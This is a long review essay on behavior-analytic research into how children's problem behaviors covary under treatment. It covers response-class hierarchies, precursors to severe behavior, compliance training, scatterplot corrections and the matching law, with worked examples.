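The two improvements probably had different causes. The taught request gave the pupil another way to get what his problem behaviors had been getting him. Extra help may have removed the need for those behaviors, since a pupil who can do the work has less reason to escape from it. Both kinds of treatment can reduce a whole class of problem behaviors without the teacher having to deal with each one separately, which would be hard to do for behaviors that have not yet appeared.

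However, the successful treatments differed from blocking in two ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects. They covered the whole class of behaviors instead of just one, and they offered the pupil an alternative. Blocking every behavior in the class without offering an alternative would separate the two, though schools should be reluctant to try it. Each successful treatment was also used with only one pupil, so the study is more useful as evidence that such improvement can happen than as a guide to choosing a treatment.

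Shukla and Albin (1996), in *Effects of Extinction Alone and Extinction Plus Functional Communication Training on Covariation*, came closer to isolating the alternative. As Heinicke describes the case, an adolescent boy with severe to profound disabilities used several problem behaviors to escape from demands. They ranged from fairly mild ones, such as pushing the task materials away, to more severe ones, such as hitting himself and kicking people. All of them earned a break, but he used the severe forms much more than the mild ones.

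The researchers then put only the mild forms on extinction. The boy pushed materials away less, but the severe forms, which still earned breaks, became more frequent. When the researchers added communication training to the same extinction, every form dropped to near zero, even though the severe forms could still earn him a break.

So extinction of the mild behavior made the boy more violent only while he lacked a good substitute. The arrangement was also fairly realistic, since many parents and teachers unintentionally reward a kick while ignoring a push, because they can hold out against the push but not the kick.

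His case seems to conflict with the findings of Kelley and colleagues, in which communication training usually needed extinction or blocking of the problem behavior to work best. One possible explanation is that asking served this boy better than kicking, since it takes much less effort and may have got him his break just as quickly. Shukla-Mehta and Albin (2005), in *Understanding Intra-Response Class Covariation from the Matching Theory Perspective*, examined this idea with a nine-year-old girl who had a severe disability. They again compared extinction of selected behaviors with communication training, and the results agreed with the matching law.

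### The order in which behaviors appear

Many children show milder problem behaviors before their most dangerous one. They may whine, then scream, then hit. When the behaviors in a response class occur in a predictable order, researchers call the class a response-class hierarchy. Shabani (2005), in *Development of an Analogue of a Response-Class Hierarchy*, lists several things that could determine the order, including how much effort each behavior takes, how soon it produces reinforcement and how much it produces.

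Lalli, Mace and colleagues (1995), in *Identification and Modification of a Response Class Hierarchy*, tested whether one person's problem behaviors, which usually seemed to occur in the same sequence, formed a hierarchy. A therapist made demands and allowed an escape from them only after one chosen behavior, while the researchers measured each behavior's latency, or the time until it occurred. In a hierarchy, the person should try the earlier behaviors first when only the last one earns a break, and should stop at the first when that one earns it. The latencies did follow a predictable order. The researchers also added a vocal response to the class, which gave the person an acceptable way to escape the demands.

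Harding, Wacker and colleagues (2001), in *Analysis of response class hierarchies with attention-maintained problem behaviors*, used a similar method with two people whose functional analyses had given unclear results. They put each form of behavior on extinction separately and found that the mild and severe behaviors appeared to belong to one class. The mild behavior nearly always came first.

A hierarchy can mislead an assessor. If every problem behavior earns attention during a functional analysis, a child who whines first may never go on to hit, and the analyst may conclude that the hitting has some other cause or has gone away. This may have happened with the two boys in the North Texas thesis, whose other problem behaviors emerged only under extinction. The hierarchy also suggests that an adult who ignores whining but gives in to screaming is teaching the child to start with screaming.

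The adolescent in Shukla and Albin's study was an exception. He preferred kicking and self-hitting even when pushing his work away would have earned him a break, perhaps because people had responded to his kicks faster or for longer. A behavior's severity therefore doesn't always match its place in the hierarchy, and someone who judges the order by how alarming the behaviors look may get it wrong.

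### Buttons instead of blows

These questions are hard to study with dangerous behavior because the researcher has to let it happen. Shabani, Carr and Petursdottir (2009), in *A Laboratory Model for Studying Response-Class Hierarchies*, replaced the problem behaviors with three buttons. The nearest was easy to press, and each of the other two was farther away and stiffer than the one before. The participants were children with and without developmental disabilities.

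In the procedure Heinicke describes, the researchers first rewarded presses on one button at a time with snacks or tokens, so that the children learned that each button could produce a reward. Then they made rewards available on all three. Three of the four children mostly pressed the easy button. When presses on it were no longer rewarded, most of the pressing moved to the medium button, and when the rewards resumed, the children returned to the easy one. In a second experiment, the researchers used extinction to look for a fixed order, or hierarchy, and found one in three of the four. Shabani's earlier dissertation, which has the same two-part design, reports a hierarchy in three of five participants.

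The model has a clear advantage over clinical cases because the researchers created the response class themselves and knew exactly what maintained it. When they treated one behavior in the class, the next-easiest way of getting the same consequence increased. Explaining that increase doesn't require a hidden motive or a change in the child's general mood.

Hierarchies can depend on differences in reward as well as effort. *Parameters of reinforcement and response-class hierarchies* extended the method to people with intellectual disabilities. Hierarchies emerged for all five participants when the rewards differed in quality, but for only three of six when they differed in rate and two of eight when they differed in delay. Any prediction about which behavior will come next therefore depends on the person and on how the options differ.

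Much problem behavior gets a person out of something unpleasant, so it matters whether the model also applies to avoidance. Heinicke describes an experiment by Mendres and Borrero in which eleven college students clicked on colored squares. The three squares required 5, 15 and 25 clicks. When clicking earned money, the students adjusted to whichever squares were paying and earned the most for the least effort. When they had to click to avoid losing money, they still generally favored the square that required the fewest clicks, but they did less well when they needed to use more than one square.

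### Warnings before dangerous behavior

A precursor is a behavior that tends to come shortly before a more serious one. For example, one person in earlier research waved their fingers before poking an eye. If both behaviors earn the same consequence, a clinician can study the harmless precursor and use what she learns to treat the dangerous behavior.

Fritz, Iwata and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Analysis of Precursors to Severe Problem Behavior*, tried to identify precursors more rigorously. Earlier researchers had chosen likely precursors from caregivers' reports or informal observation, which could miss some. They had also watched many instances of the dangerous behavior before confirming that the precursors were connected to it, and so lost much of the benefit of studying precursors instead.

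Their first study involved 16 people with intellectual disabilities, aged 3 to 54, who attacked others, hurt themselves or destroyed property. In trials of up to five minutes, a therapist ignored the person, gave instructions or, for some, took away a favorite item. Once the target behavior occurred, the therapist provided the relevant consequence and ended the trial. The assessment continued until ten trials had included the target. Observers then went through the videos with a checklist covering sounds, facial expressions, postures, movements and other behavior. They left out milder versions of the target, such as pushing if the target was hitting.

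Writing *T* for a trial that includes the target and *P* for one that includes the possible precursor, the researchers required that

- p(*T* | *P*) be greater than both p(*T* | not *P*) and p(*T*), and
- p(*P* | *T*) be greater than both p(*P* | not *T*) and p(*P*).

A behavior qualified as a precursor if the target was more likely in trials with that behavior than in trials without it, and the behavior was also more likely in trials with the target than in trials without it. All 16 people had at least one qualifying behavior, and one person had 16. Each assessment took 11 to 30 trials and less than two and a half hours.

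This test is less demanding than it appears. All four inequalities come from the same trial counts, and if one is true, so are the others. Together they require only that the two behaviors occur in the same trials more often than chance would predict, by any margin. One girl, Liv, needed only 11 trials to reach ten with property destruction, so only one trial lacked it. Her three precursors were happy sounds, hand-flapping and mouthing objects, and none of them occurred in that trial. But a behavior unrelated to the target that occurred in three of the 11 trials at random would miss that trial about 73 percent of the time, and would then meet every criterion. The researchers did make the trials without the target last about as long in total as the others, so the comparison was fairer than the count suggests. Still, with dozens of sounds and movements on video, some false precursors are likely.

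The second study, by Fritz and colleagues, is therefore more important. They ran separate functional analyses of the precursors and the severe behavior for eight people, and the results matched in seven. That many matches would be unlikely if the precursors were mostly accidental. In these seven people, behaviors that differed in form seemed to share a consequence. The eighth case is a reason to check for a match, since a clinician who assumed one might design the treatment around the wrong consequence.

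In the third study, the researchers treated precursors in two people, across three analyses. They first provided the relevant consequence continuously, whatever the person did, then gradually less often while reinforcing an appropriate alternative. Precursors decreased, appropriate behavior increased and severe behavior stayed rare. The treatment worked both when the behavior got the person something and when it got them out of something.

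A clinician who ignored the precursors would risk making the severe behavior worse, as happened when Shukla and Albin ignored the mild forms. Fritz and colleagues avoided that risk by making the consequence easy to get before they began to limit access to it.

### Free stickers on a timer

Heinicke used buttons to study free, or noncontingent, reinforcement more closely. In this procedure, the reward arrives on a schedule regardless of behavior. It is a common treatment for problem behavior, and the teacher who visits the pupil's desk every few minutes is using a version of it. In most clinical use, the target behavior also stops earning the reward. But if other behaviors still earn it, the pupil could switch to one of them.

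Four preschool children without disabilities could press a left or right button to earn stickers or similar small prizes, while a middle button never earned any. All three buttons were the same distance away, so none took more effort to press. The children could also turn to another activity, such as sorting beads. Heinicke first rewarded the left and right buttons in turn, then together, and then applied the treatment to whichever one the child pressed more. Pressing that button no longer earned prizes, which arrived on a timer instead. Every press of the other button still earned a prize. She set the timer to half the average time between the child's presses on the preferred button, so free prizes came about twice as fast as the child had been earning them there.

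Each child went through the treatment twice, and between the two treatments pressing either button produced rewards again. The table shows Heinicke's results for the untreated button.

| Child | First timer | Untreated button | Second timer | Untreated button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keith, 4 | 9 seconds | Decreased | 10 seconds | Decreased |
| Ann, 3 | 9 seconds | Decreased | 10 seconds | Decreased |
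| Lynn, 4 | 4 seconds | Decreased | 5 seconds | Decreased |
| Marie, 5 | 11 seconds | Increased | 6 seconds | Decreased |

Keith stopped pressing altogether as soon as the first treatment began. In the second treatment, he kept pressing the treated button for a while before stopping.

Ann took longer to train because she kept pressing left, middle and right in quick succession. Telling her to think before each press made no difference, but five guided presses before each session ended the pattern. Her preferred button changed between treatments, so Heinicke treated a different one the second time. Both times she stopped pressing almost completely.

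Lynn also quickly stopped pressing both buttons. During her second treatment, Heinicke increased the time between free prizes in steps from 5 seconds to 90, and finally to five minutes, so that Lynn got one free prize at the end of a session. Lynn still did not start pressing again.

Marie responded differently to her first treatment. When the left button stopped producing prizes, she moved to the right one and earned prizes there in addition to the free ones. In the second treatment, with a timer nearly twice as fast, she persisted briefly and then stopped pressing either button.

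Heinicke favors the explanation that frequent free prizes made further prizes less worth working for, and that Marie's 11-second timer was too slow to have this effect. Heinicke also calculated how often a prize followed within three seconds of a press on Marie's untreated button. In the last five sessions of the first treatment, the probability was between .89 and 1, against a background probability of .33 to .59 that a prize would arrive anyway. Pressing clearly raised Marie's chance of a prize, which fits the explanation. Lynn's results fit it less well. If free prizes had reduced Lynn's pressing only by satisfying her, she should have started pressing again once they became scarce, since one button still produced a prize every time. She may have lost interest in the game or in stickers.

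The seven decreases out of eight also call for cautious interpretation. Heinicke notes that in five of the treatments, the child may hardly have been pressing the untreated button beforehand, leaving little to decrease. In two of those five, the child pressed it during treatment and got a prize, but still did not start pressing it regularly. Marie had been using both buttons before her first treatment, so this doubt does not apply to the one increase.

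Heinicke concludes that the results appear to support the common practice of treating the most frequent problem behavior without tracking the rest, though she calls for replication. Four children pressing equally easy buttons are not enough evidence for that conclusion. A teacher probably can't give attention twice as often as a pupil was getting it, and if she gives it less often than that, the pupil may do as Marie did. It is safer to keep recording the milder behaviors and, if one increases, to try giving the reward more often.

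### When nobody has tested for a shared consequence

This reasoning depends on knowing that the behaviors belong to one class, but researchers do not always test that experimentally. *Shining a Light on the Challenging Behaviors of Adolescents with Comorbid Diagnoses*, a more recent report, places the helpful behavior of an adolescent called Danny, such as washing dishes, in the same functional class as his aggression and property destruction, because all of it seemed to bring attention and things he liked. The evidence was an interview, a questionnaire and three sessions of written observations. The staff's questionnaire answers pointed to escape from demands and access to preferred items, but Danny's own pointed to attention. The conclusion may be right, but observing what usually follows a behavior is weaker evidence than changing the consequence and seeing whether the behavior changes.

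Repetitive behavior, or stereotypy, is harder still. Some children with autism rock, flap their hands or hum for long periods, often with no obvious response from anyone else. Researchers usually suppose that the sensation itself maintains the behavior, a process they call automatic reinforcement. Rapp, Vollmer and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Response Allocation in Individuals with Multiple Forms of Stereotyped Behavior*, studied five children with autism or related disabilities. They identified a child's most frequent repetitive behavior and prevented it.

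In three children, another repetitive behavior that the researchers had not restricted also declined. According to Heinicke, restriction also increased one or more other forms of repetitive behavior in some participants. Either result could be explained after the fact in terms of response classes. An increase might mean that the child found another way to get the same sensation, as when Sprague and Horner blocked one problem behavior and others increased. A decrease is harder to explain this way, because preventing hand-flapping does not supply the sensation that flapping provided.

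Heinicke objects that Rapp and colleagues ran no functional analyses to confirm that a child's different forms of stereotypy had the same source of reinforcement. Other people's reactions sometimes maintain stereotypy, so automatic reinforcement is not a safe assumption. Even if all the forms are automatically reinforced, meaning only that nobody else has to provide the reinforcement, they may not share a consequence. Humming produces sound and flapping produces movement, and a child might like both for unrelated reasons.

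Another experiment came closer to testing the consequence. Rapp and colleagues gave three children objects to play with. One child switched from the repetitive behavior to the objects, one did not change, and the third switched only when the objects produced the same kind of stimulation that the repetitive behavior appeared to produce. For the third child, this match is some evidence of what maintained the behavior, and it does not depend on two repetitive behaviors having changed together. The same test could be applied to several forms of behavior. If one source of sound replaced a child's humming and tapping but not his rocking, it would be reasonable to class humming and tapping together and leave rocking out.

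Until someone does this, the declines that Rapp and colleagues found have other possible explanations. Hand-flapping may usually have set off bouts of rocking. Preventing the flapping would then reduce the rocking too, even if the two behaviors shared no consequence.

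## Behaviors that look unlike and still change together

A functional analysis can show that two behaviors share a consequence, but only if someone thinks to test both. Wahler (1975), in *Some structural aspects of deviant child behavior*, instead recorded many behaviors over a long period and then calculated which ones varied together, regardless of their form or function.

### Clusters at home and at school

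Wahler studied two boys who had been referred for psychological help. Observers watched them at home and at school for about three years, using a code with 19 categories for the boy's behavior and six for what the people around him were doing. After a two-month baseline, Wahler correlated the categories. Each boy had a group of behaviors that varied together, but the group found at school did not predict which behaviors went together at home.

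Different clusters of behavior in different places suggest that something about each place links the behaviors, perhaps the tasks, the people or the consequences. If a boy were simply restless by temperament, his fidgeting, arguing and unfinished work should go together everywhere.

But some behaviors may be in a cluster by chance. Nineteen categories make 171 possible pairs, and about nine would pass the usual significance test even if no two behaviors were related. A better test is to change one behavior and watch the rest. Wahler later used contingency management, which means deliberately changing a behavior's consequences. By later accounts, when he treated one behavior, others in its cluster changed too.

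The other behaviors might have changed because people started treating the boy differently once the target behavior improved. For example, a mother who argues less with her son has more time to notice his homework. Wahler could look for such changes in the six social categories, but by the same accounts, those categories did not explain the results. This rules out only the consequences that the observers coded. Observers using six categories will miss many glances and changes of tone, and some consequences, like the sensations that may maintain stereotypy, don't involve other people.

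*The ecological assessment of an autistic child* used similar methods with one boy and found that his behavior was more closely tied to other people's. Observers recorded 16 of his behaviors, and six behaviors of adults and other children, in three settings over about six months. The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group the behaviors that varied together. The boy's self-stimulatory behavior (an older name for stereotypy) tended to be low when he was attentive to his surroundings. Most forms of it were also lower when adults gave him more attention. This correlation could mean that the attention drew him away from the repetitive behavior, or that adults found him easier to approach when he wasn't doing it.

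### Reinforcing only compliance

In the 1980s several researchers deliberately changed a single behavior, compliance with adults' requests. Slocum and Vollmer (2015) explain that compliance is a natural choice because, when a child misbehaves to get out of a task, doing the task is a ready-made alternative that may covary with the misbehavior. To put such misbehavior on extinction, an adult has to keep the demand in place, which can mean physically guiding the child through the task. That may be undesirable, and it can be dangerous or impossible if the child is bigger or stronger than the adult. If rewarding compliance also reduced the misbehavior, the adult might not need to use physical guidance.

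In *Compliance training and behavioral covariation in the treatment of multiple behavior problems*, Russo, Cataldo and Cushing (1981) worked with three children who generally refused adults' requests and had several other problems, such as crying, aggression and self-injury. The researchers reinforced compliance, defined as a correct response to a request from a preset list, and left the other problems untreated. As compliance rose, crying, aggression and self-injury fell.

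They used a multiple-baseline design, staggering the start of training across therapists. That guards against coincidence, but it can't separate the effects of compliance from the effects of rewarding it. A therapist who begins to reward compliance also becomes more generous, and children may cry less around generous people whether or not they comply. The same problem arises when parents carry out the treatment. *Parent training to increase compliance in a young multihandicapped child* describes a mother who learned to give clear commands, persist with them and pay appropriate positive attention to her four-year-old, who had severe developmental and physical disabilities. The child complied more and also spent more time on task, which the paper reports as a collateral effect. But clearer instructions and more attention from the mother could have increased time on task directly, rather than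 through compliance.

### Changing each behavior in turn

Parrish, Cataldo and colleagues (1986), in *Experimental analysis of response covariation among compliant and inappropriate behaviors*, used five successive conditions to raise and lower compliance and inappropriate behavior in turn. Whichever one they treated, the other moved in the opposite direction.

A correlation would be weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether either behavior affects the other. If a girl throws fewer toys on the days when she complies more, complying may keep her from throwing them, or throwing them may keep her from complying. Or both may depend on how well she slept, without affecting each other.

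Suppose an adult now rewards compliance in a reversal design, and toy-throwing falls whenever the rewards are available. Sleep is then an unlikely cause, but the rewards may have reduced throwing by improving the girl's mood. To test this, the adult rewards toy-throwing instead. If rewards simply made her more cooperative by improving her mood, she should still comply more. If she complies less, the mood explanation becomes less plausible, because she gets rewards in both conditions and only what she has to do for them has changed.

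The adult can also discourage toy-throwing without rewarding compliance. If compliance still rises, the rise can't be a direct effect of rewarding it. Each further condition is another test that could rule out a rival explanation, and a correlation provides no such test.

Parrish and colleagues conclude that behaviors unlike in form can be "functionally related," meaning that changing one changes the other. Behaviors can be related in this way without producing the same consequence, so they don't necessarily belong to the same functional response class. The two-way result in the compliance experiments doesn't require a shared response class, although Heinicke lists those experiments among demonstrations of covariation within one. A child can't put a toy in the box and throw it across the room at the same time, and competition between the two behaviors would also make them move in opposite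 directions.

Parrish and colleagues tested inappropriate behavior as a group, so their test also doesn't show that every problem behavior a child has will decline as compliance rises. An overall decline can hide a behavior that stayed the same, and that behavior, such as biting, may be the one a parent cares about.

### Rewards that did not depend on compliance

A simpler way to deal with the generous-therapist problem is to give the rewards regardless of what the child does. According to Heinicke, applied researchers used this free reinforcement as a control of this kind before they used it as a treatment. Cataldo, Ward and colleagues (1986) used it in *Compliance and correlated problem behavior in children* to test whether problem behavior had fallen in earlier work because the child had to comply to get the reward.

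In a clinic, an adult gave each child a standard set of requests. Three children each went through conditions with no reinforcement, free reinforcement, and reinforcement for complying. A fourth child skipped the free reinforcement condition, in case getting free rewards first changed how a child later responded to earned ones.

When rewards came regardless of what the children did, some children complied much more and misbehaved much less, but the improvement did not last. It occurred only in children who had complied well and misbehaved little to begin with. Compliance and problem behavior kept moving in opposite directions only when the child had to comply to earn the reward.

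The contingency did matter, so Russo and colleagues' explanation still holds. However, a researcher who reinforces compliance, sees crying drop sharply and stops after a few sessions can't tell whether the effect will last. The children who improve with free rewards are also the less difficult ones, so a short trial with such children is most likely to mislead.

The other complication is a bigger problem for recommending compliance training in general. Compliance covaried with only some of the problem behaviors, and which ones differed from child to child. Cataldo and colleagues suggest that each child's learning history may determine which behaviors change together. This is plausible. One child may have learned to cry when he wants a task to end, and another when he wants to be picked up, and only the first has a reason to stop crying once doing the task is reinforced more than crying. But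 the explanation came after the results, and a clinician can't use it to predict which problems will improve. She would have to record all of them or run a functional analysis of each.

### "Do" and "don't"

Compliance is not a single behavior either. In *The class specific effects of compliance training with "do" and "don't" requests*, Neef, Shafer and colleagues (1983) reinforced children with developmental disabilities for complying with one kind of request, either "do" requests such as "Put the block in the box" or "don't" requests such as "Don't touch the lamp", and observed whether compliance with the other kind changed. They tested this first in an experiment that counterbalanced which kind of request was trained first, and then in a classroom. The effects were specific to the kind of request trained.

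Houlihan and Jones (1990), in *Exploring the Reinforcement of Compliance with "Do" and "Don't" Requests*, partly repeated this with three children aged five and six. They reinforced compliance with one kind of request, returned to baseline and then reinforced compliance with the other kind, varying the order across children. Each child's compliance improved only with the kind of request for which it was being reinforced.

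Russo and colleagues found that rewarding compliance reduced crying and aggression, which look nothing like it. Yet here, rewarding one kind of compliance had no effect on the other kind, which most adults would call the same thing. Predictions based on resemblance, or on the ordinary meaning of "obedient," would have been wrong in both cases.

Houlihan and Jones also noticed that as two of the children got better at complying with "don't" requests, their inappropriate behavior tended to increase. This is the reverse of the relationship Parrish and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that if stopping earns praise, the child has to start before he can earn it. An adult normally says "don't touch the lamp" to a child who is touching the lamp or about to, so praise meant to reward obedience rewards the whole sequence of reaching for the lamp, hearing the request and stopping.

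A later study offers some support for this. In *Reinforcement of compliance with positive and negative commands*, Zielinski, Levine and Houlihan (1992) found that adults tended to give more "don't" commands as children's compliance with them rose. The children may have been giving adults more reasons to say "don't," but adults may also have used the command more because it had started to work. Recording what the child was doing just before each command would help to separate the two explanations.

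Zielinski and colleagues' other results are mixed. In some phases, compliance tended to spread from the reinforced kind of command to the other, and in some, compliance with both kinds covaried with inappropriate behavior. Their study suggests that the divide between "do" and "don't" commands is less absolute than the earlier experiments implied, and it gives reason to doubt any unqualified claim about how compliance training affects misbehavior.

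The child may also learn something narrower than compliance. Davis and colleagues (1992) warn that under the usual procedures, the child often comes to respond to the intervention itself rather than to the original request. A boy might ignore "come here" unless he sees the tray of rewards or hears the warning that follows a refusal. They add that children often replace refusal with other forms of coercion. A child who can no longer get out of tidying up by ignoring the request may discover that a tantrum works. Whether collateral changes are mostly good therefore depends partly on which behaviors researchers record, and for how long.

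### Behaviors that already varied together

All of these studies compare a child's untreated behavior before and during treatment. *Further Generalization Technology*, by Pigott, Fantuzzo and Gorsuch (1987), points out that this comparison can mislead if two behaviors already covaried before treatment. When both improve, a researcher may conclude that the treatment's effect spread to the second behavior, when that behavior was only changing along with the first, as it always had.

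Pigott and colleagues propose scatterplots as a remedy. Each point represents one day, with the treated behavior plotted along the bottom and the untreated one up the side. The researcher can then see how closely the two were related at baseline, whether that relationship accounts for the apparent spread of the treatment's effect, and whether treatment changed the strength of the relationship. They demonstrate the procedure on six hypothetical data sets.

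Suppose a teacher rewards a boy for following instructions, and an observer also records how much of each lesson he spends paying attention, which nobody rewards. The figures below are invented.

| Day | Phase | Compliance (% of requests) | Attending (% of lesson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | 40 | 44 |
| 2 | Baseline | 20 | 34 |
| 3 | Baseline | 60 | 52 |
| 4 | Baseline | 30 | 28 |
| 5 | Baseline | 50 | 42 |
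| 6 | Treatment | 80 | 57 |
| 7 | Treatment | 70 | 55 |
| 8 | Treatment | 90 | 65 |
| 9 | Treatment | 75 | 59 |
| 10 | Treatment | 85 | 64 |

Average compliance doubles, from 40 percent to 80. Average attending also rises, from 40 percent to 60, but compliance training may not have produced that gain.

But the boy was already attending more on the days when he complied more. The straight line that best fits the five baseline days is

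expected attending = 20 + 0.5 × compliance.

On this line, each extra point of compliance goes with an extra half point of attending. At 80 percent compliance, the expected attending figure is 20 + (0.5 × 80) = 60 percent, which is what the observer found. The corrected estimate of the spread is the observed figure minus the expected one, or 60 − 60 = 0. If attending had averaged 75 percent, it would have been 15 points higher than the old relationship predicted. If it had averaged 45 percent, it would have been 15 points lower than predicted, though a simple before-and-after comparison would show a small gain.

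A line through the five treatment days also has a slope of 0.5, so the two behaviors are related as they were before, only at a higher level. If attending had stayed near 60 percent whether compliance was 70 or 90 percent, the treatment would have weakened the relationship between them.

The treatment may have improved the boy's attention even if the corrected spread is zero, depending on why the two behaviors covaried. If complying leads to attending, because a boy who has just opened his book tends to look at it, then the teacher did improve his attention through a link that was already there. If both behaviors depend on how well he sleeps, then rewarding compliance should not have moved attending along the old line. Perhaps he started sleeping better in the second week, and the treatment caused neither change. The scatterplot can't show which explanation is right, but a reversal can help.

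Five baseline days are also far too few. With this much scatter, an ordinary 95 percent prediction interval for average attending during treatment runs from about 35 to 85 percent, so even the 75 percent result would not be clear evidence of extra spread. The interval is this wide partly because the boy never complied with more than 60 percent of requests at baseline, and the line has to extend well beyond the observed range. With forty baseline days scattered in the same way, the margin would shrink from about 25 points either side to about 7, and 75 percent would stand out. In practice the margin would be somewhat wider than that, because good days tend to come in runs and forty consecutive days provide less information than forty independent ones. A clinician can seldom ask a family to wait through a baseline as long as Wahler's two months while a child is hurting himself.

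### The test in a Minnesota school

Cataldo was an author of the 1981, 1983 and both 1986 compliance papers, so a check by someone else was useful. Houlihan's (1989) doctoral dissertation, *The Search for an Effective Treatment for Noncompliant Children*, provided one at an elementary school in southern Minnesota. Three boys and a girl, aged three to five, had daily 45-minute sessions. Houlihan reinforced compliance in one phase and on-task behavior in another. People often regard these two as similar in form, so for two of the children he added keeping both feet on the floor as a target, which resembled neither. He also tracked academic performance without reinforcing it.

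The behaviors covaried in an ordinary classroom, but in many cases they had already covaried at baseline, before any reinforcement. Houlihan concluded that treatment had changed how much of each behavior the children produced but not the relationship between the behaviors, as in the invented example. He saw this as a reason to doubt earlier claims that a treatment had produced covariation. None of the treatments was clearly better than the others.

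His doubt about the word "produced" is fair, because a treatment that changes two behaviors that were already linked has not created the link. But his doubt matters less for the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, which showed that changing either behavior changed the other. That result would hold even if the behaviors had been linked for years before the experiment. It hardly matters to a parent whether a therapist created the link or found it, provided that crying goes down when compliance goes up.

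An existing link may even be the more useful kind, because a therapist can look for it before choosing a target. If a boy's records show that he hits less on days when he complies more, but that his humming is unrelated to compliance, then compliance training is worth trying for the hitting but probably not for the humming. The training might still not reduce the hitting, because sleep or an easy timetable may explain why he both complied more and hit less on those days.

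Houlihan, Sloane and colleagues (1991), in *Treating Preschool Children with Multiple Behavior Problems*, later reported behavioral covariation and treatment side effects in four children in a classroom. The children's ages range from three years and one month to five years and six months, as in the dissertation, so these are almost certainly the same four children and the article should not count as a second confirmation. The article's abstract also leaves out the point about baseline, so it gives a more favorable impression than the dissertation does.

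Soutor, Houlihan and Young (1994), in *An Examination of Response Covariation*, then applied scatterplots in sequence to the treatment of a boy with autism who was noncompliant and inattentive at school. They reinforced compliance and attention. When they reinforced compliance, he complied more, paid more attention and directed more speech to other people. The scatterplots suggested that compliance and attending rose together as a function of the reinforcement for compliance. The dissertation had found this kind of evidence lacking. Soutor and colleagues judged that reinforcing compliance had the broadest benefit for him. Compliance had shown no such advantage for the four Minnesota children, but this compares one child with four, and the difference may reflect which behaviors happened to be linked in each child.

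## Why untreated behaviors change

Scatterplots and correlations can show that two behaviors are linked, but not why. One possible reason is that time is limited. A boy who spends less time shouting has to spend more time doing something else, and behavior analysts have tried to predict what that will be from the reinforcement his other activities produce.

### Competition for time and reinforcement

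Under the matching law, behavior divides among the available options in proportion to the reinforcement each one provides. *Sobre a lei do efeito* (Herrnstein, 2008), a Portuguese translation of Herrnstein's 1970 paper, describes the pigeon experiment behind the law. Each bird could peck either of two disks. Each disk had its own timer, which made food available at irregular intervals, and the next peck on that disk produced the food. Together, the timers allowed at most 40 feedings an hour, and Herrnstein varied how many came from each disk. The share of pecks on the left disk stayed close to the share of food that came from it.

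The procedure did not force this result. The pigeons pecked about 100 times per feeding, so a bird that got half its food from the left disk could have made anything from 0.5 to 99.5 percent of its pecks there. But the match did depend on a 1.5-second delay after each switch between disks, during which pecking could not produce food. Without the delay, the birds tended to split their pecks evenly, regardless of how the food was divided between the disks. Problem behaviors often occur without such a delay between them. When a child shouts and hits in the same outburst, one response from an adult may reinforce both.

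For any number of responses, the law can be written as

share of behavior given to response *i* = *r*ᵢ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ),

where each *r* is the number of reinforcers a response earns per hour. Suppose a boy's shouting earns 30 reinforcers an hour, his wandering around the classroom earns 10, and everything else he does earns 20. The teacher treats only the shouting.

| Condition | Shouting | Wandering | Everything else | New request | Predicted share for wandering |
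|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 30 | 10 | 20 | none | 10/60 = 1/6 |
| Extinction of shouting | 0 | 10 | 20 | none | 10/30 = 1/3 |
| Extinction, and a request that earns 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10/60 = 1/6 |
| Extinction, and a request that earns 60 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10/90 = 1/9 |

If these are shares of an hour, extinction alone raises wandering from 10 minutes to 20, although wandering produces the same reinforcement as before. A request that replaces the lost reinforcers brings wandering back to 10 minutes. To reduce it further, the request has to produce more reinforcers than the shouting did.

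The law also predicts that everything else will double, from one third of the boy's time to two thirds. Wandering and everything else stay in a ratio of one to two in every row because the teacher has not changed the reinforcement for either. Useful behavior should therefore grow by the same proportion as wandering. If the boy wandered twice as much but read and drew no more than before, the law would be wrong about him, even though it correctly predicted more wandering. Sprague and Horner saw increases in the predicted direction when they blocked a single problem behavior, but those increases do not test this proportion.

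### What the worked example assumes

The fractions in the table are shares, and they translate into minutes only if the boy's total amount of behavior stays the same. They describe his behavior once it has settled, not during his first angry hour without attention. They also depend on every reinforcer being equally valuable and equally easy to get. If asking takes so much effort that each reinforcer it earns counts for half, the 30 reinforcers earned by asking are worth only 15. Wandering's share is then 10/45, or two ninths, which is more than before treatment.

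A bigger problem is that the example assumes wandering brings 10 reinforcers an hour however much the boy wanders. That is roughly right if the teacher looks up every few minutes and speaks to him if he is out of his seat. But if every trip around the room brings her over, twice as many trips bring twice as many reinforcers. Herrnstein explains that this arrangement is unstable because a rise in responding increases reinforcement, which strengthens responding further, and a drop does the reverse. Behavior may then go to one extreme or the other. He cites an earlier experiment that switched two pigeons from food at irregular intervals to food after an irregular number of pecks, keeping the average number of pecks per feeding the same. One bird sped up and the other almost stopped.

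Something similar may have happened with the children in Heinicke's button experiment, where every press of the untreated button produced a prize. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes how some researchers explain free reinforcement through the matching law, arguing that free rewards increase the share of reinforcement that goes with behavior other than the problem behavior. Heinicke's free prizes were much like the case in the last row of the table, so the simple calculation predicts a moderate decrease in pressing, but Keith stopped completely and Marie switched to the untreated button.

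When rewards on two tasks depend on the number of responses, strict matching implies that a person will end up doing only one of them. Suppose one worksheet earns a reward for every 5 answers and another for every 10. A student who gives 50 answers on each earns 10 rewards from the first and 5 from the second, so half of her answers produce two thirds of her rewards. Her share of answers on each worksheet can match its share of rewards only if she abandons one of them. Mace, McCurdy and Quigley (1990), in *A collateral effect of reward predicted by matching theory*, gave two students in special education a choice of this sort between academic tasks. Both worked more on the task that was rewarded more generously, but only one worked on it exclusively. Because the less-rewarded task was also schoolwork, a generous reward for one subject may reduce a pupil's practice in another.

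There is some evidence of matching in families too. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* describes a study in which parents at first reinforced their children's challenging behavior more than their appropriate behavior, and the children's behavior mostly followed the same pattern. After the parents learned to favor appropriate behavior, the children improved in proportion to how strongly their parents favored it. That supports the matching law, but the children could also have influenced their parents, since a child who behaves well gives his parents more to praise. Herrnstein also points out that if nearly every response earns a reinforcer, the shares of responses and reinforcers have to match, however the pigeon or child behaves. The study's figures are therefore informative only if the parents left much of their children's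 behavior without a response.

### Different kinds of reinforcer

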